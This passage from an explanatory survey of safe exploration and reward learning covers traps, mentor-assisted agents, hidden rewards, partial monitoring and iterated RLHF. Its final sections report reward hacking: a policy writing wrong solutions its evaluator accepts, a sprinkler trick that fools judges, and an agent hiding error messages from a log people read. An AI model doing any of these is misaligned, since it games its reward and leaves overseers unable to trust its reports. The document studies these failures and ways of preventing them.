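The agent has to calculate this probability from its beliefs about the environment, and a single average model gives the wrong answer. Suppose a rover thinks there is a 50% chance that it can climb a slope, and every attempt will have the same result. An average model treats each attempt as a new coin toss, so it predicts that the rover will get up eventually. In fact, the rover has a 50% chance of being stuck at the bottom forever.

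The same return policy also has to work across the possible environments. Every one of them may have a way back, but if it is on the left in some and on the right in others, and a wrong turn is fatal, the rover can't use it safely.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain transition, much as offline agents do. If the agent gives a move probability p of succeeding, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for the slope. The penalties never underestimate the danger, but they sometimes rule out safe moves.

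In 2012, they simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain each explorer removed:

| Required chance of being able to return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted explorer, which followed only its exploration bonus, soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98% chance of return but calculated that chance from the average model did just as badly. So in an environment with traps, caution can help an agent learn more. But no route was completely safe, and even the 98% setting leaves some risk of losing the rover.

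Here the agent relies on knowledge about places it hasn't visited instead of trial and error. The rover started with a rough height map from orbit and could measure slopes from a distance. Without such information, it could have learned that a crater had steep sides only by driving in.

Later methods start from a small area the agent knows is safe and expand it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gave a guarantee similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's with less computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) reduced the computation much further. Its agent measures how safe each state is and assumes that safety can't change faster than a known rate. For example, if a grid square has a safety margin of at least 3 and the margin can fall by at most 1 per metre, every square within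 3 metres is safe. From these squares, the agent keeps only those it can reach and return from without leaving the safe area. It then heads for the square on the edge of the area where it is most uncertain.

This agent avoids all unsafe states with a probability as high as the designer chooses. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no safety violations. However, it has to know from the start where every action leads, whereas the agents in earlier sections had to learn this. It also can't cross a dangerous strip to reach a better area.

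*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a safe area. Its agent, SOOPER, is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward, and in tests it improved while satisfying its safety constraint throughout learning. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that some methods can keep an agent safe without resets, but usually lose the original algorithm's regret guarantees. The paper's own method plans for the worst case, so the more uncertain the system is, the weaker the guarantee on how informative the collected data will be.

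### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action from someone who already knows about it. Kosoy's agent can let an advisor act for it at any step. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action at least occasionally. This solves the problem with the untried option. Suppose the advisor takes the best action 5% of the time. If the option is good, the advisor has a more than 99% chance of taking it at least once in a hundred requests. If it is bad, the advisor stays with the known option and the agent loses no reward by asking.

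The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. If at least one implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent asks the advisor to act instead. For an effective horizon of h steps, regret grows at most like h^(3/4) and the number of requests to the advisor like h^(1/4). At h = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constants that grow with the number of hypotheses.

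Real agents rarely see exactly the same state twice, so they can't ask for help in each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow infinitely many states and assume that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Their agent tries to keep the total risk of catastrophe low, not just the average risk per step, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

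The first result is a proof that similarity between states isn't enough for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The proof uses a line of states divided into many short sections, with a coin toss deciding the right action in each. If the agent asks the mentor far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over a long run a catastrophe becomes almost certain. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. In that case, the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

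That result covered avoiding catastrophe but not earning reward. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers both, in environments with traps and without resets. At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the state most similar to the current one in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If the two states are too different, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it usually acts on its own, but occasionally asks anyway to keep learning.

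The guarantee combines a limit on the number of mistakes with a limit on the risk of each. Suppose the state is a single number and T is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 32 times while acting alone. It acts alone only within 0.001 of a state where the mentor took the same action, so each disagreement adds a risk of about 0.001, for a total of about 3%. A catastrophe can lose the agent up to a million steps of reward, so the expected regret is about 32,000.

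If n numbers describe the state, regret and the number of requests both grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

In a million steps, the agent asks the mentor about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10, which is more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. They also acknowledge that the agent needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar states, which nobody has.

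The mentor's knowledge also limits what the agent can achieve. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so if the mentor never takes the untried option, the agent can stay with the known one forever and have no regret, even in the good world.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, let the agent go beyond its mentors but discourage it from trying anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also assigns some probability to a reward of −L, where L is large. Suppose L = 100 and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from its usual plan. If it gives a new plan a 99% chance of a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of −100, the new plan's expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent declines it. If the best plan it can find has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers. Mentors also take over at random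 times so that the agent learns from their actions.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, at all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor or better. They also proved that the agent, when acting on its own, won't cause any event that a sufficiently short program could recognise unless a mentor has already caused it.

The share of steps that the mentors control goes to zero, but slowly. At the millionth step, the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting a period under a mentor. With γ = 0.99, each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors still choose roughly 70% of the actions. Also, no computer could run the agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment.

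### Abstaining when losses have no limit

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. At each step it sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Acting earns a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on how negative the reward can be. The existing policy works well on a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

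Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent of this kind has to be cautious. If the average distance between inputs and the typical input is infinite, an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they would fail at the first step.

They also proved that caution can't always succeed. If every input is very far from the typical one, acting might always give a reward of 1 or might always be disastrous. As with Heaven or Hell, an agent that never acts loses up to T in the first case, and an agent that acts even once can lose about that much in the second.

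Their algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln T from the typical input and always abstains beyond it. Inside the boundary, it divides the inputs into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. The agent therefore learns from its mistakes wherever the largest possible mistake is small enough to tolerate. For a million steps and L = 1, the boundary lies at 13.8, so a single mistake loses at most about 14 points.

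The expected regret grows at most like

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability of an input beyond the boundary)

If 1% of inputs lie beyond the boundary, the second term is 10,000 over a million steps. These are opportunities the agent gives up without finding out whether they were good. The first term, ignoring constants, is about 1.9 million even for n = 1. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million, so the bound is not useful until the agent has taken tens of millions of steps.

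Here, two pieces of prior knowledge replace trial and error: an action that is always safe, and a limit on how quickly danger can increase. A car on a motorway may have no such action, since stopping can also cause a crash. The model also has no trap states, because the agent's actions never affect its later inputs. The robot in the ditch could never make up for its mistake. Liaw and Plaut point out that in their model a mistake can ruin a run of fixed length, but that the agent could make up for any particular loss if the run were long enough.

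## Outcomes the agent cannot observe

The robot in the ditch learned that its model was wrong about the steep bank. But an agent can keep acting on the same error forever if the result of the action never reaches its training data.

In the route example, the model predicts a return of 9 for the bridge, but the true return is 2. If the agent never observes the return from a crossing, it has nothing to retrain on, so the prediction stays at 9 and the agent keeps taking the bridge. Its regret is 6 on every trip, or 600 after a hundred trips, compared with 303 for the agent that could observe its returns.

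When the agent can observe payoffs, it corrects its overestimates, but its underestimates last. If it can't observe the payoff of an overrated plan, that overestimate lasts too and keeps the agent from trying anything else. The gap between the predicted and true return is still 7, but the agent can't measure it, so it no longer gets a warning when its regret is large.

Optimism doesn't help here. R-max would learn the true returns of the road and the tunnel, but its estimate for the bridge would stay at the maximum of 10, so it would cross the bridge on every later trip.

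The agent may still get partial evidence. If it can see that the bridge leads to the old town instead of the motorway, retraining lowers the prediction from 9 to 4, and the agent switches to the road without learning about the toll of 2.

### Monitored decision processes

A household robot can often see what it has done, such as spilling water, without knowing how bad it was. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to introduce a framework for hidden rewards. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with states, actions and rewards of its own. At each step:

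1. The agent chooses an action in the environment and an action for the monitor, such as asking for feedback.
2. The environment produces a reward as usual.
3. The agent sees either this reward or a blank, depending on the monitor's state and on what the agent asked for.
4. The agent also receives the monitor's own reward, which is often a charge for the feedback.

The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of both rewards, including any rewards it doesn't see, so spilled water counts against the robot even when the owner is out.

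The agent has to decide what value to use for a reward it doesn't observe, and zero is a dangerous choice. In one of the paper's examples, moving from B to A has a reward of −10 and moving back has a reward of +2, while a round trip between B and C has a total reward of 0. Asking for feedback carries no penalty. An agent that counts unobserved rewards as zero can still ask for feedback only on the way back from A. It then records a total of +2 for a round trip whose true total is −8, which makes going to A look better than going to C.

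Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling missing rewards on a nine-square grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. Each step with feedback subtracted 0.2 from the agent's total, and in two of the three versions some squares had a penalty of 10. The agent that treated missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty squares when feedback was off. An agent that skipped steps with missing rewards in training never learned to act without feedback, so when it could ask for feedback, it asked at every step.

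The method that worked in all three versions was a small reward model. For each state and action in the environment, it stores the average of the rewards the agent has seen, and the agent uses this average whenever the reward is hidden. One monitored visit to a penalty square then lowers the estimate for unmonitored visits too. Parisi and colleagues proved that this method converges to the best policy if the agent keeps exploring, can get from any state of the environment and monitor to any other, can see every reward under at least some conditions, and sees only true rewards. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

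### The coin and the button

The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, but optimism may not make it do so. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts one step from the small coin. It receives the reward for any coin it collects, but sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

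Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1, the large one is worth 1, and the agent optimistically assumes 1 for both. Without the button, it would take the small coin, see a reward of 0.1, and go right the next time. With the button, it has three plans to compare:

- It can push the button and then collect a coin, which has a predicted reward of 1 minus the cost.
- It can go straight to the right-hand coin, which has a predicted reward of 1 after a long walk.
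- It can go straight to the left-hand coin, which has a predicted reward of 1 after a single step.

The agent chooses the third plan and sees a blank. Its estimate stays at 1, so it makes the same choice in every episode and earns about a tenth of what it could.

Optimistic agents such as R-max and H-UCRL learn because the plan with the highest predicted return usually also produces new data. But that plan doesn't include pushing the button, because pushing it changes only what the agent sees, and a planner that treats its model as correct gains nothing from seeing more. Posterior sampling fails for the same reason, since the best plan in any model the agent draws also skips the button.

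More frequent rewards don't solve the problem either. In a variant of the corridor, every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties soonest.

### The price of information

Partial monitoring is an older theory of the same difficulty, for problems without states. The learner knows the rules of a repeated game, including the loss for every combination of action and outcome, but may not see which outcome occurred. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter. The filter labels each message as spam or not spam and incurs a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, but it is not told whether the label was wrong. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam.

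The paper completes a classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes, in which an opponent fixes the outcomes in advance. Regret is measured against the best single action in hindsight. Every game falls into one of four classes, and the spam filter can belong to any of them, depending on c:

| Cost of "don't know" | Class | Growth of regret over n messages | For a million messages, ignoring constants and logarithms |
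|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trivial | None | 0 |
| More than 0, up to ½ | Easy | √n | 1,000 |
| More than ½ | Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No such answer available | Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 |

The boundary is ½ because a guess has an average loss of ½ when spam and genuine messages are equally common. If asking has a loss of ½ or less, it is at least as good as guessing when the filter is most unsure. If asking has a loss above ½, it is always worse than the best guess in the short term, so the filter must accept extra loss to get information, like the agent at the button.

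The power of 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Querying m messages incurs a loss proportional to m and gives the filter an estimate of how common spam is, with an error of about 1/√m. Acting on this estimate for n messages can add a loss of about n/√m. The two losses are equal when m = n^(2/3), and each is then n^(2/3).

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four classes in a broader family of games where actions can share information. The hidden bridge is a hopeless case. If the agent cannot learn the payoff, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of trips, whatever strategy it uses.

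### Exploring without regard to reward

When information is available at a price, the agent needs some reason to pay it. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from reward entirely. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, treating "monitor on" and "monitor off" as different states. At step t, it finds the least-tried combination, which it has tried N times, and computes

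log t / N

If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The agent learns a separate set of values for each target and uses them to find its way there. It updates them like ordinary action values, but with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else. The agent always knows whether it has reached its target, so no monitor can hide this reward. In the corridor, the agent eventually pushes the button because it has rarely collected the coin with the monitor on, even though pushing the button looks worse according to its reward estimates.

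The expected number of exploring steps grows only like log t, so the share of time spent exploring falls to zero. The estimates also converge to the true values, as long as every reward is visible under some conditions and the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps.

The researchers compared their agent with five others on eight small environments. They tested each environment with all rewards visible and with five kinds of monitor, including buttons, requests that carried a penalty, and experts who were only sometimes available. Pure optimism worked best when all rewards were visible and nothing was random. Once the monitor hid rewards, the new agent was the only one to learn the best policy in the great majority of runs. However, its lead wasn't clear in River Swim, a row of six states where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. In one River Swim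 run, some of the other agents went 40,000 steps without trying certain actions with the monitor on.

These scores come from separate test episodes in which each agent followed its best policy to date, so they leave out the reward lost to exploration, which can be large. With the researchers' threshold of 0.01, an agent at step 40,000 keeps exploring until it has tried every combination about 1,060 times. In the River Swim run, the new agent had tried its least-tried combination only 374 times by the end, so it was still exploring.

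### Assuming the worst about rewards that stay hidden

An agent that explores everything equally also wastes effort on rewards it can never see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) presents an algorithm that handles such rewards differently. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and the monitor. It starts with the usual optimism, adding to each uncertain quantity a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate. The bonus never shrinks for a reward the agent can never see, so with optimism alone the agent would pursue that reward forever.

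The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen. By itself, this rule would discourage the agent from looking, so the agent spends some episodes only on trying to reveal rewards. In these episodes, it gets a bonus for actions whose rewards it hasn't yet seen. After n attempts that all produced a blank, the bonus is

1 − e^(−b/n)

This is an upper limit on the probability that the next attempt will reveal the reward, and b sets how much confidence the agent requires. With b = 5, the limit is 39% after ten attempts that reveal nothing, 5% after a hundred and 0.5% after a thousand. The agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear, but only after a long search. In practice, the number of episodes it spends searching grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

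The result is a minimax policy, which is the best policy if every permanently hidden reward is as low as possible. In the route example, suppose that returns lie between 0 and 10 and only the bridge's is permanently hidden. The agent values the bridge at 0, tries the other two routes, and settles on the tunnel, so its regret falls from 6 per trip to zero. But if the bridge were really worth 10, the agent would keep underestimating it and lose 2 on every trip.

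Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound for monitored processes on how long learning takes. With high probability, the agent is within ε of the minimax policy on all but a limited number of steps, which up to logarithmic factors is at most of order

SAH / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

Here S and A count the states and actions, including the monitor's, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The new quantity, ρ, is the smallest nonzero probability that the monitor reveals a reward. Halving ρ doubles the bound. The researchers also showed, in a simpler setting without states, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ. The bound is far too loose to be a practical estimate, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is ten billion when γ = 0.99. For the experiments, the researchers tuned the main settings by hand for each environment.

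In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding squares with a permanently hidden penalty of 10. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 method kept visiting these squares because it never updated its random initial guesses about them. The test favors the new algorithm because the hidden rewards were as bad as possible. The researchers note that the 2024 method would eventually learn to avoid the squares if its initial guesses were pessimistic.

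The broader comparison covered the 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the 2024 paper, where every reward is visible under some conditions. The new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five, so its advantage doesn't depend only on how it treats permanently hidden rewards. Planning with a model also lets it focus on what it still needs to learn. When the researchers gave it the 5% monitor's rules in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

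### Inferring hidden rewards from visible ones

These methods use tables, but a neural network can estimate unobserved rewards by generalising. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants throughout a room but sees rewards only in the left half. A tabular method cannot solve this problem, because the data don't rule out different rewards on the right. The network learned from the left half that dry plants need water, and the robot watered plants correctly on both sides.

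Cacti were then added to the right half only, where watering one gave a reward of −1 that the robot could not observe. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The network had extended a rule that was correct for everything it had seen, and visiting the cacti gave the robot no evidence against it. The failure is the same as with the hidden bridge, and here the overestimate comes from generalisation.

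As a remedy, they trained 500 reward networks and optimised the policy for the most pessimistic network in each random sample of ten. In a test with several unfamiliar plants, the ordinary policy watered one kind about four times per episode, although this figure was very uncertain. The cautious policies watered that kind about a fifth as often and watered the familiar plants more. Like a penalty for disagreement, this method can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

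### Rare outcomes

An outcome can also be missing from the data because it hasn't happened yet. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per trial has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials, and the agent needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A second bridge might return 9 on an ordinary crossing but have a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that subtracts 10,000. Accidents lower the average return by 10 per crossing, so the bridge is worth −1. An agent that predicts 9 will be right on almost every trip, but it will average 6 less per trip than it would on the road. Even 1,000 crossings without an accident are weak evidence of safety, because a bridge with a 3-in-1,000 chance of an accident would still produce such a record 5% of the time.

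A hidden payoff makes this worse. If the agent sees the result of only 5% of its crossings, the chance that it observes no accident in 1,000 crossings rises from 37% to 95%. Assuming the worst about unseen rewards doesn't help much, because the 2025 algorithm drops that assumption for an action after one observed reward, and an ordinary crossing would provide it.

Rare outcomes can also produce lasting underestimates. Suppose the probability of an accident is only 1 in 10,000, which makes the bridge worth 8, more than the road. The agent estimates each route's value as the average reward it has received there. There is a 22% chance that an accident happens within about the first 2,500 crossings. If it does, the bridge's average falls below 5, and a greedy agent switches to the road and never returns. In the other 78% of cases, the agent has already made enough good crossings that an accident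 leaves the average above 5.

### Late results and states that look alike

Sometimes the evidence arrives too late for the agent to connect it with the action that caused it. In Parisi and colleagues' household example, the owner may come home to a wet floor long after the robot spilled the water, and the robot has to work out which of its many actions caused the spill. If the floor dries before the owner returns, the robot gets no feedback.

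Delay can prevent self-correction even if every result eventually arrives. Suppose the original bridge seems to return 9, but a bill for 7 comes 30 days after each crossing, and the agent subtracts each bill from the return of the trip it makes the day the bill arrives. The agent crosses the bridge for 30 days. On day 31, the first bill arrives and the bridge's estimated return drops to 2, which is correct. On day 32, the agent takes the road, but another bill from the bridge arrives, so the road seems to return −2. The next day, the tunnel seems to return 1 for the same reason. The bridge now looks best at 2, so the agent goes back to it. Crossing it keeps the bills coming, so the agent never leaves again.

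The agent may also be unable to tell two states apart. Suppose a bridge returns 10 when it is dry and −6 when it is icy, each half the time, and the agent's sensors don't register ice. With more data, the predicted return will approach the average of 2, so the agent will take the road, which returns 5. If it could see the ice, it would cross the bridge on dry days, take the road on icy ones, and average 7.5. The prediction of 2 never matches the bridge's return on a given day, and more crossings won't fix this unless the agent finds some other clue to the ice, such as the previous day's weather.

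Researchers call such problems partially observable Markov decision processes. Hidden states can also make short trials misleading, because an option that has been idle may behave differently from one in steady use. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies a learner choosing among options whose hidden states change one way when in use and another way when idle. The paper focuses on algorithms that rarely switch options.

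## Learned reward models: correction only through new judgements

After an agent acts, it observes the next state and can check its prediction against it without human help. But the next state doesn't show whether people wanted that outcome. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements how to score behaviour, and then train the agent to get high scores. If the reward model scores a behaviour too highly, the agent repeats it and gets the same high score again.

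Suppose a language model can answer questions in three ways: plainly, confidently with invented references, or carefully after checking the facts. The reward model scores these answers 5, 9 and 4, while people who knew the facts would score them 5, 2 and 8. These are the same numbers as for the road, the bridge and the tunnel, but the driver learned the bridge's true value by crossing it once. The language model predicts a 9 for its invented references and then receives a 9, because both numbers come from the same network. With no gap between prediction and reward to reveal the error, each answer has a regret of 6 (8 minus 2) until someone judges one.

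*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this in an experiment on reasoning problems, where the reward came from an evaluator model that answered questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model being trained had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Training stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the problems, or even 1%.

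### What a comparison reveals

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so most reward models learn from comparisons. They usually calculate the chance that a person prefers one answer to another with the formula RENEW uses for imagined runs, replacing each run's log-probability with an answer's score r. For reward models, though, the comparisons are about which behaviour people want. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data can identify only differences in reward, so adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well.

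In the example, the reward model gives the plain answer a 2% chance of beating the confident one. If people who know the facts judge according to the formula, they will prefer the plain answer 95% of the time, so a few comparisons are enough to expose the error. After refitting, the reward model scores the confident answer 3 points below the plain one. The language model then switches to plain answers and never gives careful ones, which the reward model still underrates.

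The choice of answers to compare also matters. If the language model gives only confident answers, people will compare one set of invented references with another. They may learn to tell which is more convincing, but their choices won't show that a plain answer would have been better.

### Four rounds of retraining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on a reward model. In the iterated version, developers repeat these steps:

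1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers fit the reward model to the comparisons.
4. They train the policy to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop for four rounds with a simulated judge, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. The learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round the gold model compared answers to 1,000 instructions. Because the gold model could also score any answer, the researchers could see when the learned score kept rising while the gold score fell, which they call overoptimisation.

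In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, whereas by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. The gap between the learned and gold scores shrank with each round, but the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The new comparisons helped because they covered the kind of answers the policy had learned to give. Even when the researchers trained each reward model only on the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data the same, the policy did much better than in the first round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. Averaging reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although some ways of combining them came close to pooling when the models were larger.

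The starting policy also made a large difference. Restarting from the base policy in every round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which left less room for improvement. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies led to steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did poorly.

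Refitting therefore corrects the reward model but may not correct a policy that has learned to exploit it. In the blocking maze, Sutton's Dyna-AHC agent similarly kept its old behaviour after its model had changed. Restarting the policy removes the bad behaviour, but Wolf and colleagues note that it also limits how far the policy can improve.

### When retraining reinforces the error

Retraining can also fail when the judgements are correct, if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Suppose an answer *a* pages long has quality *a*(4 − *a*). The best length is two pages, with a quality of 4, and a four-page answer is worth nothing. The reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a number *w*. If people accurately rate the current answers, of length *a*, refitting gives *w* = 4 − *a*, which matches their ratings exactly.

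At one page, w is 3, so the policy writes slightly longer answers, and they are better. At three pages, w is still 1, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers although quality is now falling. It stops at four pages, where w and quality are both zero. Each refit before that point was accurate for the answers the policy had just given, but predicted that longer answers would be better.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call this kind of failure alignment collapse. In their small-scale tests, it was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. They show that changing a policy's answer affects its future score both through the current reward model and through the data used to train the next one. Ordinary iterated RLHF ignores the second effect.

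A policy that took both into account would maximise the score it would get after refitting. In the example, that score is (4 − a) × a, which is the true quality, so the policy would stop at two pages. Gauthier and colleagues approximate the missing part with a penalty during policy training. The penalty prevented collapse in simple simulated environments and in tests with a language model of about a billion parameters.

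The method makes the policy anticipate the judges' ratings, which may differ from true quality. If people overrate long answers, a policy that looks ahead to the next refit will write long answers. The derivation also assumes that retraining always has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks.

Wolf and colleagues' more encouraging results are consistent with this. Their best method restarted the policy at each iteration and pooled all the comparisons, which limited how far the policy could drift while the reward model caught up. Larger reward models also improved their results.

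### Lowering only the inflated rewards

A designer can sometimes write down a reward that is mostly right, such as the average speed of traffic for self-driving cars on a motorway. But an agent trained on this reward can block the on-ramp so that no slower cars join. Learning a new reward from scratch would discard everything the designer got right.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead keep the designer's reward and learn a correction g to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which needn't be very good. This avoids comparing one set of invented references with another, because the reference policy is unlikely to block the ramp too.

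Suppose the designer's reward gives 9 to a run that blocks the ramp and 5 to an ordinary one, and people prefer the ordinary run. The method could fit this preference by raising the ordinary run's reward or lowering the other's, and it favours lowering the reward of the run that people rejected. If the designer's reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries to leave both rewards unchanged. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, so the method can eventually correct rewards that are too low as well.

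The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic lockdown policy, insulin doses and a small gardening game. After two corrections, it did much better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. Its final policies were better than the reference policies on all four. When the researchers removed the two preferences, training was less stable because the corrected reward began to favour the reference policy's mistakes.

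These are averages over three runs, with simulated judges whose choices followed the true reward apart from random noise. A repaired reward may also contain errors that the policy has not yet exploited. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when the researchers trained it on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved a regret bound that grows like √T over T rounds. The bound assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features, and it applies to a version of the method that can switch to comparing the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. The version they tested always used the reference policy, so the bound doesn't cover it.

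### Optimism about answers nobody has judged

In the three-answer example, the policy stops giving careful answers once the reward model ranks them below plain ones. The penalty in RLHF makes this less absolute. The policy that best balances score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(r / β)

If the plain and careful answers score 5 and 4 and are equally likely under the reference policy, the policy gives the careful one 27% of the time with β = 1. People will soon judge it, and refitting the reward model will raise its score. With β = 0.1, the policy gives the careful answer about once in 22,000 tries.

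*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with this penalty, a learner can act greedily on its current estimates, without added optimism. Its regret over T rounds grows only like log T, as good as earlier bounds for optimistic methods. In the paper's experiments, the greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones. In most of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a greedy agent can remain stuck with a poor policy forever.

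But the penalty may be too weak for this to work in practice. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, cite an earlier result that the number of samples needed without deliberate exploration can grow exponentially with 1/β. They also find a flaw in the theory behind earlier exploration bonuses. Those bonuses favoured reward models under which the best policy would score highly, but raising the scores of all answers to a prompt equally is enough to achieve this. Comparisons identify only differences between scores, so an equal increase changes neither the fit to the data nor the resulting policy. With some other penalties in place of the KL divergence, the bonus even favours answers that the reference policy already gives often.

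Their own bonus encourages answers that the policy rarely gives. One version lowers the probability of answers that the reference policy commonly gives, which leaves more probability for other answers. The researchers apply the bonus only to answers that lost a comparison, to avoid making good answers less likely.

Adding a bonus brought small gains on ordinary prompts. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter language model and a reward model as judge, the policy's answers beat the original model's 73.1% of the time without a bonus and 74.3% to 75.0% with one. The variety of the answers hardly changed.

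The bonus helped more when good answers were rare. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained only on the 12,000 maths problems that the starting model could not solve within two tries. On three maths benchmarks, with 16 tries per problem, the average share solved rose from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. This fits the results with robots, where deliberate optimism mattered most when rewards were rare.

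### Errors that the judges share

A program checked the answers in the maths experiment, so an unusual answer could score well only if it was correct. Human judges can miss mistakes, and their comparisons then train the reward model to reward those mistakes.

The gardening game shows how this can happen. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but going to a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered even when they are dry. The simulated judges knew which tomatoes were really wet, but a person who saw only the picture would prefer the trick, and every further comparison would favour it.

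*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses judges who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a person reads afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −2 if the log shows the error and −3 if the agent hides it, because then nobody fixes the problem. A person who sees an empty log assigns probability p to a hidden error and 1 − p to nothing having gone wrong, so they value the run at −3p.

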